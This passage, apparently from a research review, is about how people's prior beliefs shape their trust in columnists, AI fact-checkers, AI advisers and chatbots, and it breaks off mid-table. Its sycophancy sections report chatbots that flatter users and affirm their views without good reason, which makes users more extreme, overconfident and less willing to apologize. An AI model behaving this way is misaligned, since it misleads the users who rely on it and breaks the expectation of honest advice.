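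No experiment has measured how much of a single belief-consistency effect comes from motive and how much from inference. Thaler's experiment removes the inference, and most of the others leave the two mixed. We can roughly estimate the split in the columnist example by assuming that Ruth and Daniel have motives as strong as those of Thaler's participants.

If Ruth's prior belief is 0.8 and Daniel's is 0.2, honest inference takes her estimate of the columnist's reliability to 0.62 and his to 0.29. If Ruth's wish also multiplies her odds that the columnist is reliable by 1.2, and Daniel's divides his by 1.2, the estimates become 0.66 and 0.25. The gap grows from 0.33 to 0.41, so motive accounts for about a fifth of it. With milder prior beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, honest inference would produce a gap of 0.10. The same motives would raise it to 0.19 and account for nearly half of it. But people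 who disagree mildly probably also care less, which would make the motive's share smaller.

On these figures, inference explains most of the gap between people who strongly disagree about a claim and know nothing else about its author. Motive also contributes, but less. Its share could be larger when people feel more strongly than they do in a paid online task. The title of *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, which tested Americans' responses to information about the health care law passed under Obama, suggests this.

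The division also takes as given Ruth's and Daniel's prior beliefs, which may have come from earlier wishful thinking. On the murder question, the average guess was about 56 among participants who preferred the Republicans and 50 among those who preferred the Democrats. The right answer was 53, so True News would give the average member of each group an unwelcome message, and Fake News a welcome one. Across all the political questions, participants trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, but they did not trust it more on neutral questions.

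Participants who put more trust in messages favouring one party also tended to make guesses that favoured it. These differences in trust accounted for 13% of the variation in people's political guesses, compared with 7% for age, gender, race, education, income, religion and state combined. Thaler takes this as a sign that motives had shaped participants' beliefs before the experiment. If so, some of what looks like honest inference starts from a belief that people hold because they wanted it to be true. Daniel, for example, may be reasoning correctly when he judges the columnist by his own view of rent control, but he may have adopted that view years ago because it suited him.

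## How people judge AI fact-checkers and advisers that contradict them

Suppose Ruth and Daniel get their information about rent control from a computer program instead of a columnist. It owns no flats and belongs to no party, so they have less reason to suspect its motives. Many people also assume that machines are objective, a rule of thumb called the machine heuristic. But people can lose trust in a source without suspecting its motives. If the program's answer is that rent control doesn't reduce the supply of housing, Ruth can conclude that the program isn't very good.

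### A correction about guns

Amaddio and colleagues ran their two studies of an automated fact-checker in 2023. American participants read that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest rate in 50 years. According to the fact-checker's correction, gun ownership hadn't changed over that period, so it couldn't explain the fall in crime. The false claim suits people who favour gun control, so the correction was unwelcome to them. The researchers measured each person's stance on a scale from 1 to 7 by averaging their attitude to gun control and their political ideology.

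The 302 participants in the first study weren't told how accurate the fact-checker was. Their guesses averaged 70% but ranged from 0 to 100%. After the correction, supporters of gun control still believed the false claim more than opponents did. Each additional point of support for gun control went with 0.29 points more belief in the claim, on a scale from −3 to 3. But participants' stance made no detectable difference to how reliable or biased they found the fact-checker.

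People who favoured gun control seem to have rejected the verdict without thinking less of the fact-checker, but the correction may instead have lowered their trust in it. Before reading the correction, they expected the fact-checker to be slightly more accurate than other participants did, so ending with the same opinion as the others could mean that theirs had fallen. Everyone read the same correction, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

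In the second study, 1,072 people read the same claim and correction. Half then read that the fact-checker was 67% accurate in analysing public safety data, close to the best that automated systems could do when the researchers planned the study. The other half read that it was 97% accurate. This time, people's stance on gun control did predict how reliable they rated the system. The table shows how much each outcome changed with each additional point of support for gun control.

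| | "67% accurate" | "97% accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Continued belief in the false claim (−3 to 3) | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Rated reliability of the fact-checker (1 to 7) | −0.18 | −0.08 |

The strongest supporters and opponents of gun control are six points apart on the stance measure, so their ratings of the fact-checker's reliability would differ by about 1.1 points in the 67% group and 0.5 in the 97% group. By comparison, raising the stated accuracy by 30 percentage points raised the average rating by less than half a point, from 4.53 to 4.99.

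The evidence that stated accuracy shrinks the effect of stance is fairly weak. Both differences in the table had *p*-values of about 0.02, and the researchers decided to collect most of their data after looking at earlier batches, which makes borderline results less convincing. The difference in reliability was also clear for political ideology but not for attitudes to gun control. But the researchers randomly assigned which accuracy figure each participant read, so a general dislike of fact-checkers on one side can't explain the result.

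People in the second study who disagreed with the correction thought the system was less reliable and knowledgeable, but again they didn't clearly think it was more biased. Kennedy and Pronin found that people are quick to suspect bias in humans who disagree with them. The difference may not be because the system is a machine, though, since all participants had read that a non-partisan group funded it.

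### How much the stated accuracy should matter

Suppose Ruth and Daniel take a fact-checker's stated accuracy at face value, and it is right equally often about true and false claims. Ruth puts the probability that rent control reduces the supply of housing at 0.80, and Daniel puts it at 0.20. The fact-checker then rules that it doesn't. If the stated accuracy is 67%, Ruth's probability should fall to 0.66 and Daniel's to 0.11. If it is 97%, they should fall to 0.11 and 0.01. The gap between them would be 0.55 at 67% accuracy and 0.10 at 97%, about four fifths smaller. In the experiment, the effect of stance on belief was only about a third smaller in the 97% group.

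Trust in the system followed the calculation more closely. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source that has a 34% chance of being reliable, and otherwise guesses, is right 67% of the time. After the unwelcome verdict, Ruth should trust such a source 0.28 less than Daniel does. If the source is right 97% of the time, the difference should be 0.10, about two thirds smaller. The observed effect of stance on rated reliability fell by a little more than half, from 0.18 to 0.08 per point.

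Inference alone could explain why people on one side rated the system lower and why the stated accuracy mattered. Amaddio and colleagues offer both this explanation and a motivated one, in which people look for a reason to dismiss an unwelcome correction and find it in the 67% accuracy rate. Participants changed their beliefs less than 97% accuracy warranted, but many may not have believed that figure, since they rated that system's reliability at 4.99 out of 7 on average.

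The link between stance and belief was also weaker among people who generally trusted AI. In the second study, each point of stance added 0.42 points of belief among people with low trust and 0.13 among those with high trust. The researchers measured trust instead of assigning it, so other differences between the two groups could explain this result.

### Which sources the AI cites

A fact-checker can also gain credibility from the sources it cites. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans a piece of partisan misinformation that either suited their politics or didn't. Participants then saw an AI verdict that cited a source from their own political side, a source from the other side or a third party.

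Participants' opinions of the AI fact-checker and its verdict consistently depended on whether the fake news suited their politics. The source the AI cited mattered only for some combinations of source and story. When the false story favoured the participant's own side, citing a source from that side made the correction more effective, as when an AI cites a conservative outlet to correct a false story that conservatives like.

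This makes sense if people ask whether the source would have said the same thing anyway. If a tenants' union criticizes rent control, Daniel has quite a good reason to change his mind. But the advantage Zhu and colleagues report is in correcting beliefs, and an AI could change people's minds this way without improving their opinion of it.

### Professionals and their own judgment

Automation bias, the usual worry about computer advice, is the tendency to rely on a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted their other evidence. They found no automation bias, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

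In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already expect. They found no significant difference between advice from the algorithm and advice from the human expert. This gives no sign that people are more even-handed with a machine, though it doesn't prove the two effects are equal. Following advice on this basis is harder to defend than Ruth's trust in the columnist, because the expectation came from a stereotype about a group and gave participants no information about this teacher.

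Professionals have better grounds for their expectations. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers to help close off the area around a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each case a mock AI system recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from interviews with officers which location most police would choose. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually escape in fast cars by motorway, so the location near the motorway agreed with professional judgment.

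The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Recommendations that agreed with professional judgment averaged about 5.3, and those that didn't averaged about 4.9. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI when it confirms what they already thought, but 4.9 is still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the officers were far from dismissing contrary advice. The true gap may be larger, since some officers probably disagreed with their colleagues about the right location.

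Half of the recommendations came with a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. These reasons had no significant effect on trust. The gap in trust between advice officers agreed with and advice they disagreed with was 0.53 points without a reason and 0.27 with one, but these estimates are too uncertain to tell whether reasons shrink the gap, remove it or widen it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations fail to win officers over.

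Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar pattern with a mock AI system for assessing patients and deciding how urgently they needed care. Mental health professionals and psychology students were more inclined to trust and accept its recommendations when these matched their own initial diagnoses. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgment, which may have been the right response if they really were more expert.

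### When one's own judgment is a fair test

An officer who is usually right can learn a lot about an adviser from how often it agrees with her. Suppose she chooses the better of two locations 90% of the time and tries two programs, one that is also right 90% of the time and one that is right only half the time. If the programs' mistakes are unrelated to hers, the good one will agree with her in 82% of cases and the bad one in 50%. After about twenty cases, she could probably tell them apart without finding out where the robbers went.

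If she is right only 60% of the time, the good program will agree with her in 58% of cases and the bad one in 50%, so she would need several hundred cases to tell them apart. If she is right half the time, she can't learn anything this way. So how much less she should trust a program that contradicts her depends on how often she is right. Selten and colleagues knew what officers tended to think but not which location was right, so the 0.4-point gap they found could be a bias or a reasonable response to worse advice.

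Agreement also becomes misleading when the officer and the program make the same mistakes. This can easily happen because developers often train AI on past human decisions. If police have always watched the motorway and missed the robbers who left by bicycle, a program trained on their records will recommend watching the motorway too, and its agreement will reassure them for no good reason. *When two wrongs don't make a right* describes an experiment on this problem in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI recommendations that mirrored the experts' flawed estimates increased confirmation bias.

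Even an officer who has tested a program fairly can misuse the result. If she and the program are each right 90% of the time, they will disagree in 18% of cases, and each will be right in half of those. If the program is instead right 97% of the time, it will be right in 78% of their disagreements. If she follows advice only when it matches her own choice, she will make the same decisions as she would have without it. Health Education England's guide for clinicians, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, warns against "confirmation bias", which it defines as accepting AI output uncritically because it agrees with one's intuition, and "rejection bias", which it defines as dismissing AI output without due consideration because it doesn't.

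It's hard to reduce overreliance on AI advice without making people ignore correct advice more often. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) examined people deciding whether two photographs showed the same face. When the AI's advice came late, and only on request or when it contradicted the person's decision, people over-relied on it less often but ignored correct advice more often.

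### Agreement and track record

People can judge advisers more directly by checking how often they turn out to be right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor". This was GPT-4.5, a language model since withdrawn, instructed to argue for a particular answer each time.

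On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Only some students found out the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The table shows how many students switched to its answer.

| | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
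|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of fifth answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of fifth answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of fifth answer, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure of fifth answer, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third experiment, in which feedback was randomly assigned and 203 students had conversations with the assistant. Each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, averaging 95%, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

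With feedback, students relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. (The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.) Reliability ratings in the first two experiments followed a similar pattern. Students rated the three assistants 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5 out of 7 with feedback, and 4.5, 3.9 and 3.9 without it, and the differences without feedback were not significant.

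The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each student had been right about two and wrong about two. Every assistant agreed with the student on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two, so students without feedback could not have told the three assistants apart by agreement alone. Because the amount of agreement never varied, the experiments also can't show how much agreement affects trust in an AI assistant.

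Jones and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people recognized good advisers without any feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could judge advisers by how often they agreed with them, which works if the shared answers are mostly right. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people when historical events had happened and gave them advice consisting of a date and a range. Someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can still tell that 1450 is absurd and that 1778 sounds about right. People have much less basis for judging an assistant's advice when there are only two possible answers and the assistant can make either sound plausible.

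The students without feedback did notice some of the errors. On the first four questions of the second experiment, the assistant that was always right persuaded them in 83% of disagreements, compared with 53% for the one that was always wrong. But they didn't hold those errors against it later. In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, one strange remark from a nurse made people doubt her next claim. The assistant that was always wrong had also agreed with two of the students' own confident mistakes, which may have restored any trust it lost.

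Feedback also showed students, by the fifth question, that two of the four answers they had been most sure of were wrong. That gave them good reason to defer to an assistant that had been right all four times, even though it was wrong on the fifth. The 67% who switched had mostly judged the assistant sensibly, and they ended up wrong because the researchers had arranged for a reliable adviser to fail.

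The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers, and everyone received feedback. This time the AI was GPT-5, and the human advisers were other participants given the same instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the fifth question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People apparently give an AI more credit for a good record, but they may have been responding to its explanations. The human advisers' messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's and sometimes gave nonsensical reasons for correct answers, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

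These experiments measured how often people took advice on questions they had no political stake in. On rent control, Ruth and Daniel might resist an assistant's arguments more, and they could wait years for feedback and still dispute it when it came. The assistants also had to contradict people half the time, which commercial chatbots don't have to do. Across the four experiments, an AI adviser that flattered someone in its first message was more likely to persuade them eventually, but the experiments did not assign flattery at random.

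## How people judge chatbots that agree with them

A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so it can agree with people who hold opposing views, whereas a columnist writes one column for everyone and will probably annoy some readers. For example, if Ruth mentions that she thinks rent control reduces the supply of housing and Daniel mentions that he doubts it, the same chatbot finds each of them studies that support their view. Each seems to have gained outside support, but the chatbot got the opinion from them.

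Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or affirm its user without good reason. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether movies are getting longer "or is it just me?" The chatbot will probably agree, and it will probably also agree if the user asks whether they are getting shorter. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which developers adjust chatbots according to how people respond to their answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

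### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

In the calculations about the columnist, an unreliable source was equally likely to make the claim or deny it, so *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim, was 0.5. Suppose Ruth's chatbot has a 50% chance of being reliable and otherwise agrees with whoever is talking to it. Then *a* is 1, and when the chatbot agrees with Ruth, her trust in it should fall from 0.50 to 0.44. If she forgets that it might be sycophantic and judges it as she would the columnist, her trust will rise to 0.62.

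Disagreement should have the opposite effect. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would never contradict Ruth, so if this one does, she should conclude that it is reliable. But if she judges it the way she judges the columnist, her trust will fall to 0.29.

Ruth's belief about rent control should still rise from 0.80 to 0.89 when the chatbot agrees with her, because the chatbot may be reliable. If it is sycophantic, she has become more confident for no good reason, although she made no mistake. Her own opinion has been used twice as evidence, much as in double counting. According to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a team led by Kartik Chandra of MIT proved in February 2026 that sycophantic chatbots can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

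Daniel's confidence in the opposite view rises by the same amount, so the gap between them widens from 60 points to 78. If they compared their conversations, they could see that the chatbot was unreliable, because it had agreed with both of them.

### Political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how each was set up. In the first, 1,083 Americans were divided among four versions of GPT-4o. Three versions discussed gun control. One was told to validate the person's view, one was told to question it, and one had no special instructions. The fourth version, a control, talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this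 with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

People thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that disagreed were highly biased. They were more or less right about the disagreeing chatbots, which had instructions to challenge them. But the agreeing chatbots were no more neutral, because they had instructions to take the person's side.

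Ruth could make this mistake even if she didn't want to be flattered. If she thinks that nine out of ten good studies support her view, a chatbot that mentions only those studies will seem nearly fair to her, just as a balanced news report seems unfair to partisans. But the chatbot would have given Daniel the opposite account, and he would probably have called that unbiased too. Rathje and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the agreeing chatbots can't all have been arguing for the side with the better evidence. These ratings are the clearest evidence from research on agreeable chatbots that agreement inflates credibility.

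These results also differ from those for automated fact-checkers. In the studies by Amaddio and colleagues, people who disagreed with a fact-checker's correction didn't clearly think it was biased. The chatbots may have seemed more like opponents because they kept arguing throughout a conversation, while the fact-checker gave a single verdict about a statistic.

The conversations also changed people's opinions. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so an ordinary chatbot may harden opinions less than one told to agree.

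In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the agreeing chatbots gave facts that supported the person's view, and others validated it without giving any facts. The disagreeing chatbots were divided in the same way. People ended up with more extreme attitudes after agreement than after disagreement only when the chatbots gave facts. But people enjoyed the conversation mainly because of validation. A chatbot that just lists the evidence for one side could therefore make someone's attitude more extreme without being especially pleasant to talk to.

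Chatbots that agreed with people also made them more likely to see themselves as better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This could further increase their trust in the chatbot, because people who think more highly of their own judgment should be more impressed by a source that shares it.

### Advice about personal conflicts

It's hard to say what a chatbot should tell people about gun control, but for their experiments on personal advice, Cheng and colleagues used Reddit votes as a rough standard. They chose four dilemmas from a forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether the writer behaved badly. In all four, the voters had decided against the writer and GPT-4o had taken the writer's side.

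Participants imagined that they were the writer and read either GPT-4o's affirming reply or one that told them they were in the wrong. GPT-4o also wrote the critical replies, using the Reddit users' arguments but the style of the affirming replies (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The two replies therefore differed in their verdict and arguments but sounded similar.

In another experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

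The table shows how much higher people's ratings were after affirmation than after criticism. Performance trust is belief in the adviser's capability, and moral trust is belief in its integrity, so they roughly match the two traditional parts of source credibility. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, AI adviser (804 people) | Imagined conflict, AI or human adviser (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
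|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |

People rated the quality of the affirming answers 9 to 15% higher. Those who read them were also less willing to apologize. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

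These experiments had no neutral adviser, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell whether people trusted the affirming adviser more than usual or the critical one less. The experiments by Collins and colleagues also left it unclear whether expected claims raised trust or unexpected ones lowered it.

The affirming replies to the imagined conflicts were worse advice by the Reddit voters' standard, so their higher ratings look inflated. But Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants for their view of the conflict before showing them the reply. Someone with no opinion might have found the reply convincing and trusted its author for that reason, rather than because it matched a belief they already held.

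In the live chats, people already had their own view of the conflict, but no independent person had judged who was right. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so they had good reason to distrust a chatbot that condemned them. Each chatbot's verdict was set before it received the story, so neither deserved more trust than the other, but participants could not have known this.

In the experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. Participants rated replies with the human label 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trust. The label made no detectable difference to how right people felt, or to how much affirmation increased that feeling, so people can apparently think less of an AI adviser and still be just as influenced by it.

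### When agreement looks insincere

Participants in these experiments often described the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* suggests that this is partly because models tend to express approval in neutral, academic language. One user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this was "unconventional" but seemed to come from "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

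If neutral language hides sycophancy, people might notice it more easily when a chatbot also compliments them. Sun and Wang (2026) tested this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* with 224 people, who each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. All four began with a balanced overview and then asked for the person's opinion. Two then adapted to that opinion, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while the other two continued to give both sides. One chatbot in each pair praised the user, and the other used a formal tone without praise.

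Participants then rated how artificial, insincere or eager to please the chatbot had seemed. The table shows the resulting authenticity scores, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Adapted to the user | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |

Adapting to the user made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less so. Judging by the standard errors, neither effect is clear on its own, but the difference between them is statistically significant (*p* = 0.033). Participants' comments fit this pattern. A man who had talked to the complimentary, adapting chatbot compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another man, who had talked to the neutral one, noticed that it was agreeing with him but attributed this to the quality of his arguments: "I think I was making good points".

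Sun and Wang conclude that trust follows the same pattern as authenticity. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from a statistical model in which authenticity leads to trust, not from a comparison of average trust in the four chatbots. It's also unclear how much the compliments themselves mattered. The chatbots that gave compliments scored 4.97 on a measure of how warm and complimentary they seemed, and the others scored 4.81, so participants barely noticed the difference. The neutral chatbots were also more formal, which may have made their agreement seem more considered.

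Participants also felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws when the chatbot adapted to them, scoring 2.09 on a combined measure of these reactions, compared with 2.75 when it gave both sides. Edwards and Smith's model of how people judge arguments predicts this, because agreement gives people no reason to search for objections. Here, people became more critical when the chatbot kept mentioning the other side, even though it didn't oppose them.

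### Compared with an ordinary chatbot

Most people use chatbots that have no specific instructions to agree or disagree. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three modified versions, all based on GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. A mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons the user might be right, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement before accuracy.

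The ordinary version was fairly sycophantic. On three sets of questions that came with a user's opinion, it chose the answer that matched the opinion 72 to 80% of the time; an even-handed chatbot would average about 50%. Naveed and Fain also gave all four versions factual questions and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. When no user argued with them, all four did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

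Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each use one version of the chatbot to discuss three matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.73 for the objective version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. People also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

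Participants therefore trusted the chatbot somewhat less when it was less agreeable than usual, but making it more agreeable than usual didn't increase their trust. Perhaps an ordinary chatbot already agrees with people about as much as they could want. Or participants may not have noticed the extra agreement, since they averaged only about three exchanges per topic.

Naveed and Fain tested accuracy on factual questions but trust in discussions of opinions, so their results don't show that people trust a chatbot more when it is less accurate. The objective version may not have been any more accurate in these discussions. It also had a different tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. Tone may even hide disagreement. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) suggests this as a reason some participants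 were unsure whether a respectful chatbot had disagreed with them.

These ratings therefore show that people approve less of a more independent chatbot, but not that they give the ordinary one too much credit. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective version added more to their drafts than those with the mildly sycophantic one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably, so an independent chatbot may annoy people without giving them any benefit they can see.

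### Liking, trust and apparent neutrality

People can enjoy talking to a chatbot without believing it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) let people choose between AI response styles. Most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Their preference is therefore weak evidence about credibility, as are the enjoyment that Rathje and colleagues measured and the satisfaction that Naveed and Fain measured.

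People can also trust a chatbot that doesn't take their side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 13 of the participants who talked to an agreeing chatbot (76%) described it as friendly and informative, as did 12 of those who talked to a balanced one (63%). These groups are too small to show whether agreement made any difference.

People can also trust one chatbot more than another without seeing it as more neutral. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the affirming AI more than the critical one, but described both as objective equally often. In the political conversations, by contrast, people saw much more bias in a chatbot that disagreed with them. The results may differ partly because Cheng and colleagues counted how often people mentioned objectivity in their own words, and someone could easily doubt a chatbot's objectivity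 without mentioning it. The subject may also matter, since a friend who criticizes you over a quarrel with your sister can still seem impartial, but people who hear an argument against their view of gun control may assume it comes from the other side.

Some users notice when a chatbot agrees too readily. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had become suspicious because ChatGPT praised every question, and others because it contradicted itself when they changed the wording. One person who relied on it for a startup proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Others tested it by comparing its answers with those of other models or by pretending to be someone else. But people dealing with trauma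 or isolation often wanted the affirmation. The users in these discussions are probably more alert to sycophancy than most, since people who never notice it have no reason to post about it.

Such tests help because they show how likely the chatbot is to agree regardless of the facts. Ruth could start a new conversation, claim to support rent control and say she doubts that it reduces the supply of housing. If the chatbot agrees with her again, its earlier agreement gave her no evidence, and her belief should go back from 0.89 to 0.80. If it tells her she is wrong, she has much more reason to trust its first answer.

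## What happens when readers are told who the human author is

Ruth had to test her chatbot to find out how readily it agrees with people, but she can often learn something about a newspaper column from its author's name. Readers may recognize the author as a professor who has studied housing for thirty years, which is evidence of competence, or as an adviser to a political party, which shows the author's political side.

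Evidence of competence should make agreement matter less, as it did in the earlier calculation for a columnist with a good reputation. Knowing the author's side may make agreement matter more, because readers on opposite sides draw opposite conclusions from it. Suppose the columnist advises a party that Ruth supports and Daniel opposes. Before reading the column, Ruth thinks the probability that the columnist is reliable is 0.7, and Daniel thinks it is 0.3. If their prior beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, Ruth's estimate of the columnist's reliability should rise to 0.79 after she reads the column, and Daniel's should fall to 0.15. The gap would be 0.64, compared with 0.33 for a columnist neither of them knew anything about. The party connection also gives Daniel a reason he can defend for dismissing a column he already wanted to reject.

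To measure how an author's name affects trust, an experiment needs a group that reads the same text without a name. Otherwise, if people trust a column more under one name than under another, we can't tell whether the first name raised trust or the second lowered it.

### Experts, laypeople and unsigned statements

In one experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues showed 87 Norwegian students statements collected from the internet. Some statements came with a relevant institution as the source, such as the University of Oslo for a claim about its student numbers. Others came with a person whose job was unrelated to the subject, such as a restorer, or with no source. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the truth of statements with no source at 4.06. They gave higher ratings to statements from the expert institutions (4.36) and lower ratings to those from laypeople (3.73).

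Naming a source that readers distrust doesn't always make them believe a claim less. In another experiment, German students believed headlines from invented news outlets about as much as headlines with no outlet (ratings of 3.43 and 3.49, which don't differ reliably), even though they trusted the invented outlets much less than real ones (3.52 against 6.96 out of 9). They rated headlines from real outlets higher, at 3.90. Nadarevic and colleagues didn't vary whether the statements agreed with what students already thought, so their experiments can't show whether an expert's name reduces the belief-consistency effect.

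Unlike these students, Ruth and Daniel also have a firm opinion on the subject. The meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues shows that source information still matters to such people, but less. Among readers without a prior attitude, a credible source had a smaller effect on those who knew a lot about the subject (0.46 standard deviations, against 0.75 for the rest). Among readers who already had an attitude, knowledge made no reliable difference (0.24 against 0.33). Kumkale and colleagues suggest that people who have an attitude use it to judge the message, whatever else they know, while people without one rely on their knowledge, and on the source if they don't know much.

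Kumkale and colleagues inferred whether participants had a prior attitude from the topic, assuming for example that people have one about gun control but not about a fictitious product. Other differences between the topics could therefore explain part of the result. About a quarter of the studies included a group that read the message with no source, but they used these groups only to compare how quickly the effects faded. Their averages therefore don't show how much a credible source increases persuasion and how much a less credible one reduces it. The averages also cover only attitudes, not ratings of the source.

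### CNN, Fox News or nobody

A news outlet's name can be evidence of both its competence and its political side. In July 2017, Clayton, Davis and colleagues showed 3,932 Americans three sentences from a news article about health care reform (*Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, 2019). The excerpt appeared under a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. One version correctly reported that under the new bills in Congress, young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26, while the other falsely reported that they would lose this cover at 18. Participants then rated the accuracy of the false claim from 1 to 4.

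People who had read the false version found the claim more accurate, whichever party they supported, and the header made little difference. The one exception was that the false version raised Democrats' belief in the claim by 0.20 points less under the Fox News header than under no header. Even here, Democrats' response didn't differ reliably from Republicans'. Clayton and colleagues conclude that readers don't judge a report by its outlet alone.

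This is good evidence against the idea that people automatically reject whatever a disliked outlet reports. It is much weaker evidence about the belief-consistency effect, because Clayton and colleagues chose a rule that was popular with both parties, so neither side had much more reason to agree with the excerpt. The study also measured belief in one claim, not the credibility of the outlet or the article. Some participants may have taken the question as a check on whether they had read the excerpt, in which case the header would not have affected their answer. Clayton and colleagues consider this unlikely, since earlier research found that people with no incentive to pass such a check responded to corrections in nearly the same way.

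### Party labels on policies

Party labels had a much larger effect in the experiments in Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). American students with strong political views read what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed welfare policy, which was either generous or stringent. In the liberals' versions, the generous policy paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, and the stringent one paid $250 and cut off all aid after 18 months. Some students read only about the policy. Others also read that Republicans in Congress supported the generous policy, or that Democrats supported the stringent one. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 7, from one experiment with 54 liberals and another with 28 conservatives.

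| | Generous policy | Stringent policy |
|---|---|---|
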